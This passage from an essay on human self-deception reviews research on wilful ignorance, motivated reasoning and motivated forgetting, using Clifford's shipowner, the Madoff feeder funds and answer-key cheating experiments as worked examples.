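A person might leave the button alone without wanting an excuse. They might not have understood the game or been paying attention. They might also have meant to take the $6 regardless, so the information was no use to them.

Vu and her colleagues tested whether inattention could explain everything. They found that people who clicked to see the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who received it automatically. If people had clicked more or less at random, the two groups should have been about equally generous, so generous people were evidently more likely to look. But this doesn't show that those who didn't look wanted to protect their self-image, because openly selfish people would also have had little reason to click. Careful people might also be both more attentive and more generous.

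If everyone who stayed ignorant were avoiding the truth deliberately, small changes to the screen should matter less than they do. In an experiment by Zachary Grossman, 42% of participants stayed ignorant when they could do so by ignoring the button that revealed the information, but only 25% did when they had to answer yes or no to whether they wanted it. Laziness could explain the difference, but so could self-image, since pressing "no" makes it harder for people to pretend that they simply didn't look.

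Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this more directly with 6,421 people. They added control conditions in which staying ignorant could not protect anyone's image, and many people still avoided the information. Concern for their image played a part, but a much smaller one than expected. In an earlier version with fewer participants, Exley and Kessler (2021) estimated the effect of image concerns at less than half of what the usual method would suggest.

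In the most informative study, *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), the same 878 people made three decisions about dividing money. When they divided it between themselves and a charity, 23% stayed ignorant. The other two decisions were between two charities, where people had nothing to gain from ignorance. In these, 20% stayed ignorant when they had to weigh fairness against the total amount given, and 13% did when one option was plainly better once they looked.

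When participants had their own money at stake, 41% of the decisions to stay ignorant came from people who looked at the information in both of the other situations. A third came from people who never looked, which suggests inattention, and 19% came from people who looked only when there was no difficult choice to make. Even in the first group, many chose selfishly when fully informed, so they may not have needed an excuse. Only 21% of those who stayed ignorant with their own money at stake fitted the whole pattern of looking in the other situations, being generous when informed and being selfish when they could avoid knowing.

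These are inferences from behaviour, and Pesch and colleagues present their categories as approximations. Their participants also stayed ignorant less often than those in most studies. Still, the 21% figure is better evidence about self-deception than the 40% from the meta-analysis, because it excludes most people who were merely bored or selfish. Vu and Molho describe another result that boredom does not easily explain. People who usually avoided witnessing unfair treatment, and so avoided having to punish it, tended to punish it when an experimenter made them watch. They apparently had standards they would have felt obliged to act on.

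### The Madoff feeder funds

A click in an experiment is worth about a dollar, but the managers who sent their clients' money to Bernard Madoff had far more at stake and many years to ask questions. Madoff, a well-known New York broker and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, claimed to invest his clients' money but ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. When the FBI arrested him in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. Much of the real money had reached him through "feeder funds", which collected it from investors and passed it on. The largest, Fairfield Sentry, belonged to the Fairfield Greenwich Group and, on paper, had about $7 billion with him.

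Several warning signs were public or easy to discover. Madoff kept custody of the assets he was supposedly trading, so investors relied on his own statements as proof that the assets existed. His auditor was a suburban firm with one active accountant. In May 2001 the trade publication *MARHedge* and the financial weekly *Barron's* reported that professionals could not understand his results. *Barron's* called its article "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" because Madoff asked investors not to talk about him.

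Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns for a competitor, repeatedly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. In a 2005 memorandum, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, he pointed out that Fairfield Sentry had lost money in only 7 of 174 months. He also calculated that the market had too few options for Madoff to be following his stated strategy.

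Some firms investigated Madoff and avoided him. The French bank Société Générale examined his business in 2003 and put him on a list of people its staff should not invest with. Aksia, which advised investors on hedge funds, looked into his auditor and told its clients not to invest. Neither firm had to prove fraud, because investors can decline if they cannot confirm that the assets exist.

Asking questions would not necessarily have revealed Madoff's fraud. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him and had examined and investigated him several times, but had never properly verified his trades with an independent party. Madoff used those examinations to reassure investors. A fund manager who heard that the SEC had found nothing had some evidence that Madoff was honest, though it was much weaker than a record of the trades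 would have been.

The inspector general's report also reproduces emails from Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm with an indirect stake in Madoff's fund. In 2003 and 2004 its executives wrote that they didn't understand how he made his money, were worried about his auditor and couldn't reconcile his reported trades with the market. The firm reduced its stake, but the emails show that people could seriously doubt Madoff for months without concluding that he had made up the trades.

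The best-known record from Fairfield Greenwich is of a telephone call in December 2005, before SEC staff were due to question the firm. Madoff told Fairfield's executives that the conversation had never happened, then advised them on what to say. Massachusetts regulators published a transcript in 2009 and alleged that Fairfield's checks on Madoff had fallen far short of what it promised investors. Fairfield settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The call is good evidence that the executives were willing to help Madoff manage the SEC, but it doesn't establish that they knew the trades were fictitious.

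In a 2014 agreement with federal prosecutors, JPMorgan Chase, Madoff's bank, accepted a statement of facts about its own conduct. In October 2008 it had told the British authorities that Madoff's returns looked too good to be true, and it had withdrawn most of its own money from feeder funds, which invested with Madoff. It did not alert the American authorities. The bank had already questioned Madoff's returns by then, so it failed by not reporting its suspicions to them rather than by avoiding the question.

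Fees gave the feeder funds a reason not to press Madoff. He charged only commissions on his supposed trades and let the funds keep the usual hedge-fund fees. A fund with $7 billion that charged 1% a year and a fifth of the profits would have earned $210 million in a year when Madoff reported a 10% gain. Markopolos thought it suspicious that Madoff would leave that much money to other people. But the fees would have tempted a manager who knew about the fraud as much as one who avoided finding out, so we cannot use them to tell the two apart.

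Other managers seem to have trusted Madoff. René-Thierry Magon de la Villehuchet, whose firm raised money for Madoff in Europe, had invested his own and his family's money as well as his clients'. He killed himself less than two weeks after Madoff's arrest. Markopolos said that de la Villehuchet would not listen when he tried to warn him. Like a shipowner who puts his own children on board, de la Villehuchet seems to have believed that the money was safe, even if he judged the evidence badly.

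An investor could also have suspected Madoff of the wrong crime. His brokerage handled a large volume of other people's share orders, and some professionals wondered whether he was trading ahead of those orders, an illegal practice called front-running. His profits would then have been dishonest but real. Markopolos listed front-running as a possibility, though he considered a Ponzi scheme much more likely. Investors who suspected front-running had a good reason not to ask how Madoff made his money, so avoiding the question does not show that they had guessed the profits were fake.

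The harshest explanation is that the fund managers were complicit. Irving Picard, the trustee who recovers money for Madoff's victims, accused Fairfield's leaders of knowing about the fraud or turning a blind eye to it. Prosecutors convicted Madoff's employees and his auditor but did not charge the heads of the large American feeder funds with taking part. In 2010 Judge Victor Marrero allowed investors to pursue fraud claims against Fairfield. He ruled only that their allegations, if true, could support a case. The same year Judge Louis Stanton dismissed the SEC's fraud claims against Cohmad, a brokerage that referred clients to Madoff. He thought the SEC's own complaint suggested that Madoff had fooled Cohmad's staff as well. Most of the large cases ended in settlements, so no trial established what the managers had believed.

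In a 2011 prison interview with *The New York Times*, Madoff said that banks and funds "had to know", and described their attitude as "If you're doing something wrong, we don't want to know." He was well placed to judge, but he also had good reason to spread the blame. Wilful ignorance fits the evidence best for people who had specific doubts and avoided the obvious check, but the evidence does not justify treating everyone who sent him money as one of them.

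### When not asking counts as knowing

The legal doctrine of wilful blindness treats some people who arrange not to know a fact as though they had known it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the United States Supreme Court required that the person believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so carelessness is not enough. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and as a description of the mind this is surely right. The doctrine makes more sense as a judgement that such people are about as blameworthy as those who know.

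Courts can also penalise a failure to ask without finding that anyone was wilfully blind. Picard sued to recover money that banks and funds had withdrawn before the collapse, but those who had received it in good faith had a defence. A district judge had ruled that Picard could defeat this defence only by showing that they were wilfully blind. In 2021 a federal appeals court adopted a less demanding test, under which recipients could lose the defence if they knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and did not investigate diligently. A fund can fail that test even if its managers never suspected fraud.

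The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, also counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but makes an exception for a person who actually believes that the fact does not exist. A shipowner who thought his hull was probably rotten and cancelled the survey would count as knowing it was rotten. The exception would cover Clifford's shipowner, because he had talked himself into sincerely believing that his ship was sound.

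## Weighing evidence in favour of what one wants to believe

Clifford's shipowner had already heard that his ship might be unsafe, so he could no longer avoid the warnings. Instead, he weighed them against the ship's past voyages and convinced himself that it was safe, as he wanted to believe. This is motivated reasoning, which means seeking or judging evidence in ways that favour the conclusion one wants.

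### Building a case

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational and to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new theories. They don't realise that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they would have looked for different facts and perhaps justified it equally well.

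In experiments, Kunda, Sanitioso and Fong led some students to think that extraversion is an advantage and others to think that introversion is. The second group recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, recalled them faster, and rated themselves as less extraverted. But whichever trait they had heard praised, extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than introverts did, because their memories limited how much the wish to have the praised trait could change their view of themselves. Praise of introversion might bring introverted behaviour to mind even in someone with no wish to be introverted, so these results do not completely isolate the effect of the wish.

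People can more easily believe what they want when a question is vague. Someone who wants to think he is sensitive can define sensitivity as whatever he is good at. Kunda describes research by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clear ones. The tendency shrank when the researchers told them which definition to use.

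### A higher standard for bad news

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes another psychologist, Daniel Gilbert, describing the experiment. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it would turn green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting that the strip wouldn't change.

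Gilbert's column, excerpted in Decision Science News, also describes people judging a student from a stack of cards with unflattering information. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

People in these experiments accepted welcome evidence quickly and kept checking unwelcome evidence, much as Mele's theory of error costs would predict. They didn't have to ignore any evidence to favour the conclusion they wanted. The shipowner could do the same by asking for a second opinion only if the first surveyor condemned the hull.

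### Giving bad news half weight

A small calculation shows how much uneven weighing can do. Suppose the shipowner starts with a probability of 0.5 that his ship is sound and then hears a series of independent reports, each of which is right two times in three. A good report is twice as likely if the ship is sound as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, therefore tells him to double the odds that it is sound. (Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.) A bad report should halve them. After *G* good reports and *B* bad ones,

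new odds = old odds × 2^(*G* − *B*).

Five good and five bad reports cancel out, so he should end where he started. Now suppose he gives each bad report only half its proper weight, *w* = 0.5:

new odds = old odds × 2^(*G* − *wB*).

The same ten reports multiply his odds by 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Since he started with odds of 1, his probability is now 5.7 / 6.7, or about 0.85.

| Good reports | Bad reports | Belief with equal weights | Belief with bad news at half weight |
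|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

The more mixed evidence this man hears, the more confident he becomes. The third row has one good report for every two bad ones, which is what a rotten ship would produce on average, so he could collect reports about one for years without tending to learn that it was rotten. Nine bad reports out of ten would still persuade him that the ship was rotten, which is the kind of limit Kunda had in mind.

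### Paying people to be right

Economists have tried to measure these weights by paying people more for reporting their beliefs accurately. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective information about their intelligence and beauty. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their beliefs were much less predictable and depended little on how strong the news was, and they became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the information made no difference.

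Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, gave students an IQ test and asked how likely they thought it was that they had scored in the top half. The students then received four signals about whether they were in the top half, each of which was right 75% of the time, and gave a new estimate after each one. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers asked what chance of winning $3 they would find as attractive as winning $3 if they had scored in the top half.

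The main analysis covered 656 students and left out those who ever moved their estimate in the wrong direction or never moved it at all, though the conclusions also held with them included. On average, the students revised their beliefs only 35% as far as Bayes' rule required. They gave good news a weight of 0.37 and bad news 0.30, where 1 is full weight. The 224 students who got two good and two bad signals had learned nothing about their rank, yet they ended up 4.8 percentage points more confident.

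This bias is real but much milder than the one in the table. With the weights that Mobius and colleagues measured, five good and five bad reports would raise the shipowner's belief from 0.5 to only about 0.56. The students' larger error was being too cautious about all evidence.

Some of the students came back a month later to judge a robot's ability from the same kind of signals, and they followed Bayes' rule much more closely. This suggests the original bias had to do with their self-esteem, although only 39 of them passed the researchers' checks. High scorers on the IQ test were as biased as low scorers, so weak reasoning is unlikely to explain the bias.

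Fear can have a similar effect. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) asked 1,116 people in four experiments to say which of two patterns they had seen, such as stripes tilted left or right. One of the patterns brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in three of the experiments, of losing money. People's answers did not affect the shock or the loss, but a correct answer could earn a bonus. They correctly identified 78.0% of the harmless patterns and 69.7% of the threatening ones.

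Engelmann and colleagues kept switching which pattern was the threatening one, so the gap in accuracy cannot come from a habit of seeing left-tilted stripes. Confusion caused by fear does not explain the gap either, because it would not make people better at recognising harmless patterns. In the second experiment, participants identified the pattern correctly 71.2% of the time when they had nothing to lose, 60.3% when the pattern threatened a loss, and 77.0% when it was the harmless one of the pair. The effect also did not depend on a mistaken belief that answers caused losses, since people who understood the rules showed as much wishful thinking as the rest.

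The gap ranged from about 4 percentage points in the shock experiment to 17 in the second experiment. It was larger for patterns that were hard to tell apart, and in the shock experiment it was statistically significant only for the hardest patterns. Individual participants were fairly consistent in how much wishful thinking they showed, and some showed the opposite bias.

Other experiments had different results. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, found that people gave roughly equal weight to good and bad news when only money was at stake. Coutts (2025), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared news about people's own abilities, news about their earnings and news they had no reason to care about. People updated their beliefs unevenly in all three cases, so the unevenness is hard to attribute to what they wanted to believe. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, lists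 experiments in which people responded more strongly to bad news than to good, and notes that the 2024 version of Engelmann's research found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains.

People do not discount bad news by a fixed amount, and it is uncertain how ambiguity affects the discount. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when blurred stripes made the evidence harder to read. But in a 2025 experiment described by Qiao, Hu and Papadokonstantaki found the most uneven updating when people knew exactly how accurate their feedback was, and no unevenness when its accuracy was ambiguous. The findings may differ because blurred stripes and feedback of unknown accuracy are different kinds of ambiguity.

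### The objection that no wish is needed

In the 1970s, critics argued that every experiment on motivated reasoning could be explained without appealing to motives. As Kunda summarises the objection, people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions more plausible.

Mobius and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver, and they point out that perfectly rational drivers could give such answers. Suppose that half of all drivers are safe, that only unsafe drivers have accidents, and that 24% of the unsafe ones have had one. Then 88% of drivers have had no accidents. Each of them has a 0.5 / 0.88, or 57%, chance of being a safe driver, so each is right to think that they are probably in the safer half. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative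 Performance*, calls this kind of overconfidence "apparent", but adds that some experiments have found overconfidence that this argument cannot explain.

The test-strip experiment is open to the same objection. Suppose someone who feels healthy puts his chance of having the deficiency at 5% and thinks the strip is right nine times in ten. A bad result should raise his estimate to only about 32%, and a good result should lower it to below 1%. He therefore has much more reason to recheck a bad result than a good one, whichever he hopes for.

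Some well-known findings about optimism may also have an explanation that doesn't involve motives. In a standard experiment, people estimate their risk of various misfortunes, learn the average risk and then estimate again. They seem to respond more to reassuring figures. Burton and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 300 people, using events that were neither good nor bad. *Optimism where there is none* reports the same apparent optimism, so at least part of it must come from the method.

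### Experiments that hold prior beliefs fixed

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, controlled for people's prior beliefs. Participants first guessed the answer to a factual question, choosing a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then read a message saying the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants had to judge which.

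Participants thought the correct answer was equally likely to be higher or lower than their original guess. Someone with no motive to prefer either answer should therefore trust a message saying "higher" as much as one saying "lower", even if his guess was wildly biased. But participants trusted messages more when they favoured their own political party or their own performance.

People whose guesses erred in their party's favour also tended to trust messages saying that the right answer lay even further in that direction. This weakens the original objection, because prior beliefs may themselves result from earlier motivated reasoning. A shipowner who discounts a rumour because he already trusts his ship is being reasonable only if he formed that trust honestly.

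People don't seem to trust news more just because it is good. Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, used the same method with more than 1,500 people and topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality. Participants presumably wanted the good news to be true, but they trusted it no more than the bad news. The estimate was precise enough to rule out anything more than a small effect.

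Researchers have also changed the motive directly. Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, varied how much a task seemed to reflect on the people doing it, and found that people updated their beliefs more optimistically when it seemed to reflect on them more. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, added a control condition designed to isolate the pleasure or pain that feedback causes, and found that people responded very differently to good and bad news.

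Qiao's experiment compares the same people with and without a stake in the answer. A computer drew a ball from one of two urns, X or Y, and participants saw its colour and estimated the chance that it came from X. The urns could be in either of two carts, and the mixtures of balls in them differed between the carts, so a purple ball could be evidence for X in one cart and for Y in the other. In some rounds participants earned more if the ball came from X.

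That stake raised participants' belief in X by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Most participants allowed for both carts, and the stake raised their belief by about half a point. About 17% relied on whichever cart best fitted the ball they had seen, and the stake raised their belief by 8.4 points. (A different statistical method put about a third of participants in this group.) Someone who settles on a single explanation can switch to the one he prefers, whereas someone who considers both can only lean a little towards it. For example, a ship's long record of repairs might mean that it is falling apart or that its owner looks after it. An owner who settles on the second explanation can take the record as a good sign even when it is a bad one.

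These experiments show that prior beliefs don't fully explain how people weigh evidence. Motives also matter, most clearly when the evidence concerns people's own ability or political side. The effects are mostly modest, though, and a skewed opinion alone is poor evidence that someone holds it because they want it to be true.

### What the person still knows

A person who weighs evidence unevenly need not hold a second, true belief. The shipowner in the table reaches 0.85 one report at a time, lowering his confidence too little after each bad report. He never works out that the answer is 0.5, so he doesn't have to hide it from himself. This fits the deflationary account well and involves neither paradox. But if he remembers all ten reports, he still has all the information he needs to correct himself.

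Engelmann and colleagues' bonuses give some idea of whether people secretly know better, because a larger reward should have led participants to give the right answer if they knew it. In the first three experiments, the researchers multiplied the bonus by between 20 and 200. Participants concentrated harder and took longer, but their wishful thinking did not decrease.

In the fourth experiment, people judged whether most of the dots on a screen were red or blue, which they could find out by counting. Those who said they sometimes counted became more accurate and less wishful when the bonus was high. The money apparently led them to gather better evidence rather than admit something they already knew. They may still have briefly seen the pattern correctly before the wish affected their judgement, as in the researchers' model, but if so they could not recover that first impression when offered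 £10.

An experiment by Drobner seems to suggest the opposite. According to *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, people interpreted feedback about their rank optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but neutrally when they were about to learn it. They might have been keeping a more sober estimate in reserve. But people knew whether they would soon learn the truth while they were interpreting the feedback, so those who expected to may simply have judged it more fairly from the start.

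There is better evidence that some people still suspect that what they want to believe is false. In Mobius and colleagues' experiment, about 10% of the students were willing to pay to avoid learning how they had done, and less confident students were more likely to be willing.

People can even know that a piece of evidence is worthless and still give it weight. In a doctoral thesis, Razi reports experiments in which people kept learning from information explicitly marked as false, and false good news about their futures influenced them more than false bad news did. A shipowner could know that a man was paid to praise his hull and still feel surer of the ship after hearing the praise.

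## Forgetting what one knew

A shipowner can take a bad report seriously on the day he hears it and still have forgotten it by the following spring, if he lets the warning fade while he keeps going over the compliments. Forgetting also offers a way around the dynamic paradox, as it did for Ike, the prankster with the diary. But Ike forgot his whole trick, whereas most people know that they tend to remember what suits them, which ought to make them a little suspicious when they can't remember anything bad.

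### Hiding news from someone who expects it

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models a person who either receives bad news about their own ability or receives none, which counts as good news. With some effort, they can make bad news harder to recall later, but they can't invent memories. They must later decide whether to attempt something difficult, relying only on their memory.

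In the model, people have a motive to forget because they procrastinate. They give too much weight to immediate effort, so someone who plans to write a book expects to give up too easily when the time comes. Extra confidence would help them keep going. To preserve it, they might rehearse praise, avoid reminders of failure, or blur the details of a criticism by picking a quarrel with the critic. They only need to make good news easier to recall than bad, not erase anything.

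Let *q* be the probability that there was no bad news, and *r* the probability that a person who had bad news later recalls it. Someone who recalls none either never had any, which has probability *q*, or had some and forgot it, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). By Bayes' rule, the probability that there was none is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)).

If *q* and *r* are both 0.5, this comes to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. Out of 100 such people, 50 never had bad news and 50 did, and 25 of those have forgotten it. So 75 people remember no bad news, and 50 of them never had any.

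Hiding has partly worked on the 25 who forgot, since they are now two-thirds confident that they never had any bad news. The 50 who really had none pay for it. They can be only two-thirds confident too, whereas people who never hid anything from themselves would be certain. The more often a person hides bad news, the less it means to remember none:

| Chance of recalling bad news | Belief that there was none, if none comes to mind |
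|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.57 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

Someone who knows they forget all bad news learns nothing from remembering none, so they still put the chance that there was any at 0.5. Bénabou and Tirole compare this person to a ruler whose courtiers dare not bring him bad news, so he learns nothing when they report that all is well. Suppose a student will apply for a hard course only if she is at least 75% sure that nobody has ever found fault with her work. If she starts at 50% and knows she forgets half of all criticism, remembering none makes her only about 67% sure, so she won't apply even if there has never been any.

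The gains and losses in confidence cancel out on average, but most people can still overrate themselves if each is wrong by less than those who underrate themselves. If 30% of people had no bad news (*q* = 0.3) and the rest each have a 20% chance of remembering theirs (*r* = 0.2), then 56% of people have forgotten bad news and think too well of themselves, while the 30% who had none think too badly of themselves.

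The habit of hiding bad news from oneself can also sustain itself. People who reliably remember bad news can trust their memory when it contains none, so hiding something would make them badly overconfident, which gives them a reason to stay honest. People who hide a great deal already discount the absence of bad news in their memory, so hiding one more thing carries little risk of overconfidence. Bénabou and Tirole found that either pattern could be stable for people with a moderate tendency to procrastinate, so two similar people could settle into opposite habits.

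People probably don't discount their memories as much as the formula assumes. Bénabou and Tirole allow for this by multiplying the second term in the denominator by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much people account for their own forgetting. When this number is 0.5, the belief in the example rises from 0.67 to 0.80. When it is 0, people trust their memories completely and self-deception becomes easy.

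The model weakens the dynamic paradox but doesn't eliminate it. The paradox assumes that knowing the plan ruins it. Here the person knows that they tend to forget criticism but not whether they have forgotten any this time, and that general knowledge makes the self-deception less effective without preventing it. In the example, they still see a one-in-three chance that there was bad news. That is about as much awareness of the truth as Mele's betrayed husband had, and it is enough to make someone wary of looking through old letters.

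### Bad news a month later

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, tested whether bad news fades faster than good. Participants solved ten puzzles of a kind common in intelligence tests and estimated how likely they were to rank in the top half of a group of ten. They then learned whether they had done better or worse than each of three randomly chosen members of the group. Two people with the same rank could therefore get different news, so differences in ability can't explain how they responded. Everyone had to repeat the feedback on the next screen, which ensured that they had read it.

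People who gave a new estimate the same day adjusted it in the right direction, whether the news was good or bad. Among those who gave theirs a month later, good news still had its effect, but bad news had lost much of its influence, and the people who received it were roughly as confident as before the feedback. When Zimmermann asked another set of participants what the feedback had been, those who had received bad news remembered it less accurately. They also seemed to remember less about the test as a whole.

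People who had forgotten bad feedback should have suspected more strongly that it was bad. They knew they had received feedback, and people remember good feedback well, so any they couldn't recall was probably bad. Their confidence should have stayed below its original level, but it recovered enough to suggest that people only partly allow for their own forgetting, as in the modified formula.

### Whether money brings the memory back

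Paying people more to recall bad news should make no difference if they have lost the memory, but it might help if they have only stopped bringing it to mind. Zimmermann substantially raised the payment for one group without warning, and that group recalled bad feedback more accurately. He concluded that people had suppressed the memory and could recover it when the reward was large enough.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that people still hold an unwelcome truth they are not using. In Engelmann's experiments on wishful thinking, by contrast, larger bonuses did not make people see the threatening pattern correctly. Those participants had apparently never settled on the right answer, whereas Zimmermann's had typed it into a computer.

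This evidence isn't conclusive, though. Some participants may have remembered the bad news all along and disliked admitting it for a small sum. Others may have really forgotten it, then inferred that the news was bad by thinking hard about why no good news came to mind.

Advance warning also reduced the forgetting. When participants learned right after the feedback that in a month they would have to estimate their rank again for money, the bad news had a larger effect on their later estimates. They may have tried less hard to suppress it, or harder to remember it.

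In 2020 the psychologist Ryan Carlson and his colleagues reported five experiments in which 3,190 people divided money between themselves and others and later tried to recall how much they had given. People tended to remember being more generous than they had been, even when they could earn money by remembering correctly. The error occurred mainly among those who had given less than they considered fair, and it disappeared when people did not feel responsible for the decision. A general tendency to misremember numbers would not produce that pattern.

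The results may differ because Zimmermann's participants had a gap in their memory of the bad news, and noticing a gap can prompt people to search for what is missing. Someone who falsely remembers giving $4 already has an answer, so they see no reason to search. The payments may also have been too small to overcome the wish to look generous. The evidence for motivated forgetting is uneven, and experiments on whether people forget their own cheating have not replicated consistently.

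### The answer-key studies

In 2011 Zoë Chance and three colleagues reported that people who cheat on a test may soon lose sight of why they did well. Students took a general-knowledge test, and half of them had the answers at the bottom of the page, supposedly for marking their work afterwards. These students scored higher than the others. After looking over a second test without answers, they also predicted higher scores for themselves than the others did, but they did no better. In a 2015 follow-up, the overconfidence faded over two further tests and returned when people got another chance to cheat.

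Two of the authors, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, have since faced questions about the integrity of data in other papers, and both deny falsifying any. In *The Slow Decay And Quick Revival Of Self-deception*, Many Co-Authors' record of who collected the follow-up's data, Gino's three co-authors all say that she was not involved. But Ariely is one of the three, so the finding needs support from people with no connection to the original work.

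The most thorough independent test mostly failed to find the effect. *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests* (Undorf, Mah and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with 494 people. In each one, people scored much higher when they had the answers. In three of the experiments, participants predicted their overall score on the next test, and they predicted too high after cheating in only one of the three, which was run with 88 students in classrooms. In two experiments, participants estimated their chance of getting each question right, and cheating did not make them overconfident in either.

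Across their experiments, Undorf and colleagues calculated that the data on overall scores were about 33 times more likely if cheating had no effect on overconfidence than if it had one. They also found no overconfidence when they looked only at the people most likely to have cheated. The one positive result came from an unusually hard set of questions, on which students without answers got only 23% right. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this result, since students who had not yet seen any answers predicted their scores well. Perhaps cheating misleads people most when they would otherwise have done very badly.

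In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the effect with a different task. Students judged which side of a picture had more red dots, or whether the sides were equal, when the difference was at most a dot or so. Half of them had an answer key for the first of four tests. The second of two experiments had 79 students. After the second and third tests, they received either no feedback, a message that their score was below average, or their actual score. The table shows how much they overestimated their upcoming score, in points out of 20.

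| Feedback | Answer key, test 2 | Answer key, test 4 | No key, test 2 | No key, test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| "Below average" | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Actual score | 3.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Without feedback, most of the overestimate was unrelated to cheating. Students who never had an answer key predicted nearly 12 points on the second test but scored 7.5, and guessing would earn about 6.7. Students who had been given the key predicted two points more than that group. Both groups became accurate once they saw their actual scores, but students who had been given the key remained somewhat too hopeful after a vague message.

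The same students went through all three conditions, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Their predictions for the second test were already lower in the actual-score condition before they had received any feedback in that condition. Liu and colleagues also did not pay students for accurate predictions. A high prediction is a sign of self-deception only if the students knew that they would not have the key for the second test, and the published procedure does not make clear whether they did.

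The marketing researcher Sara Dommer reported similar results with tests that offered no prize for a high score. Penn State's *Fool yourself* describes a ten-question online intelligence test taken by about 200people, some of whom saw the correct answers highlighted, supposedly so that they could track their progress. Dolan (2025) reports in *We cheat ourselves to feel smarter and healthier, study finds* that 43% of those who could see the answers got full marks, while nobody in the control group did. Those who had seen the answers also predicted higher scores on a second test, although they knew it would not show the answers.

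In another of Dommer's experiments, people had three minutes to unscramble words. Those who could inflate their scores by marking their own work claimed to have solved more, credited their intelligence more for the result, and were more likely to call the task a fair test of intelligence. This looks like self-signalling, in which people act in ways that give them favourable evidence about themselves. But Dommer acknowledges that she could compare only group averages, so she cannot say which individuals cheated. Someone who knowingly lied about their score might also have praised their own intelligence to keep their story consistent.

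The independent studies therefore support a weaker claim than the original one. Having the answers sometimes makes people expect too much of themselves, but often it doesn't. Accurate feedback seems to correct this overconfidence quickly.

### Feeling that one knew it all along

Even where the overconfidence is real, people may not have forgotten that they looked at the answers. Undorf and colleagues asked students at the end to write down their score on each test, and their memories were almost perfect. The students may instead have changed their view of how much the answers helped. Once people learn an answer, they tend to feel that they knew it already, and this hindsight effect occurs even without cheating. A student who glances at "Canberra" and thinks "of course" may remember looking but honestly conclude that she would have got it anyway.

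People who look up an answer may later believe they knew it all along. Ordinary hindsight bias could cause this mistake without any motive to deceive oneself. To separate hindsight bias from self-deception, psychologists have used trivia questions so obscure that nobody in a pre-test could answer them. In the largest of these experiments, 412 Americans saw the answers upside down at the bottom of the screen. The experimenters allowed some of them to look and told others that looking was cheating. Everyone later rated, from 1 to 7, how well they had known each answer before the experiment. For questions they had answered correctly, the average rating was 2.0 among people who were allowed to look and 4.8 among those who were not.

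That gap exaggerates the effect of cheating, because the minority who broke the rule may have differed from the rest in other ways. Across all the obscure questions, whether or not people had answered correctly, the averages were much closer, at 1.9 and 2.4. The difference still suggests that people have a stronger sense of having known something when they need an excuse for looking it up. The experimenters promised that no answer would affect anyone's pay, but some cheats may have lied anyway to avoid admitting what they had done.

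Hindsight can also make people think they knew something when they didn't. After his ship sank, Clifford's shipowner might have come to feel that he had always known it would. Former members of a group might likewise remember more early doubt than they had. A confession that "deep down I knew" is therefore weaker evidence than a note the person wrote at the time.

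## The theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others

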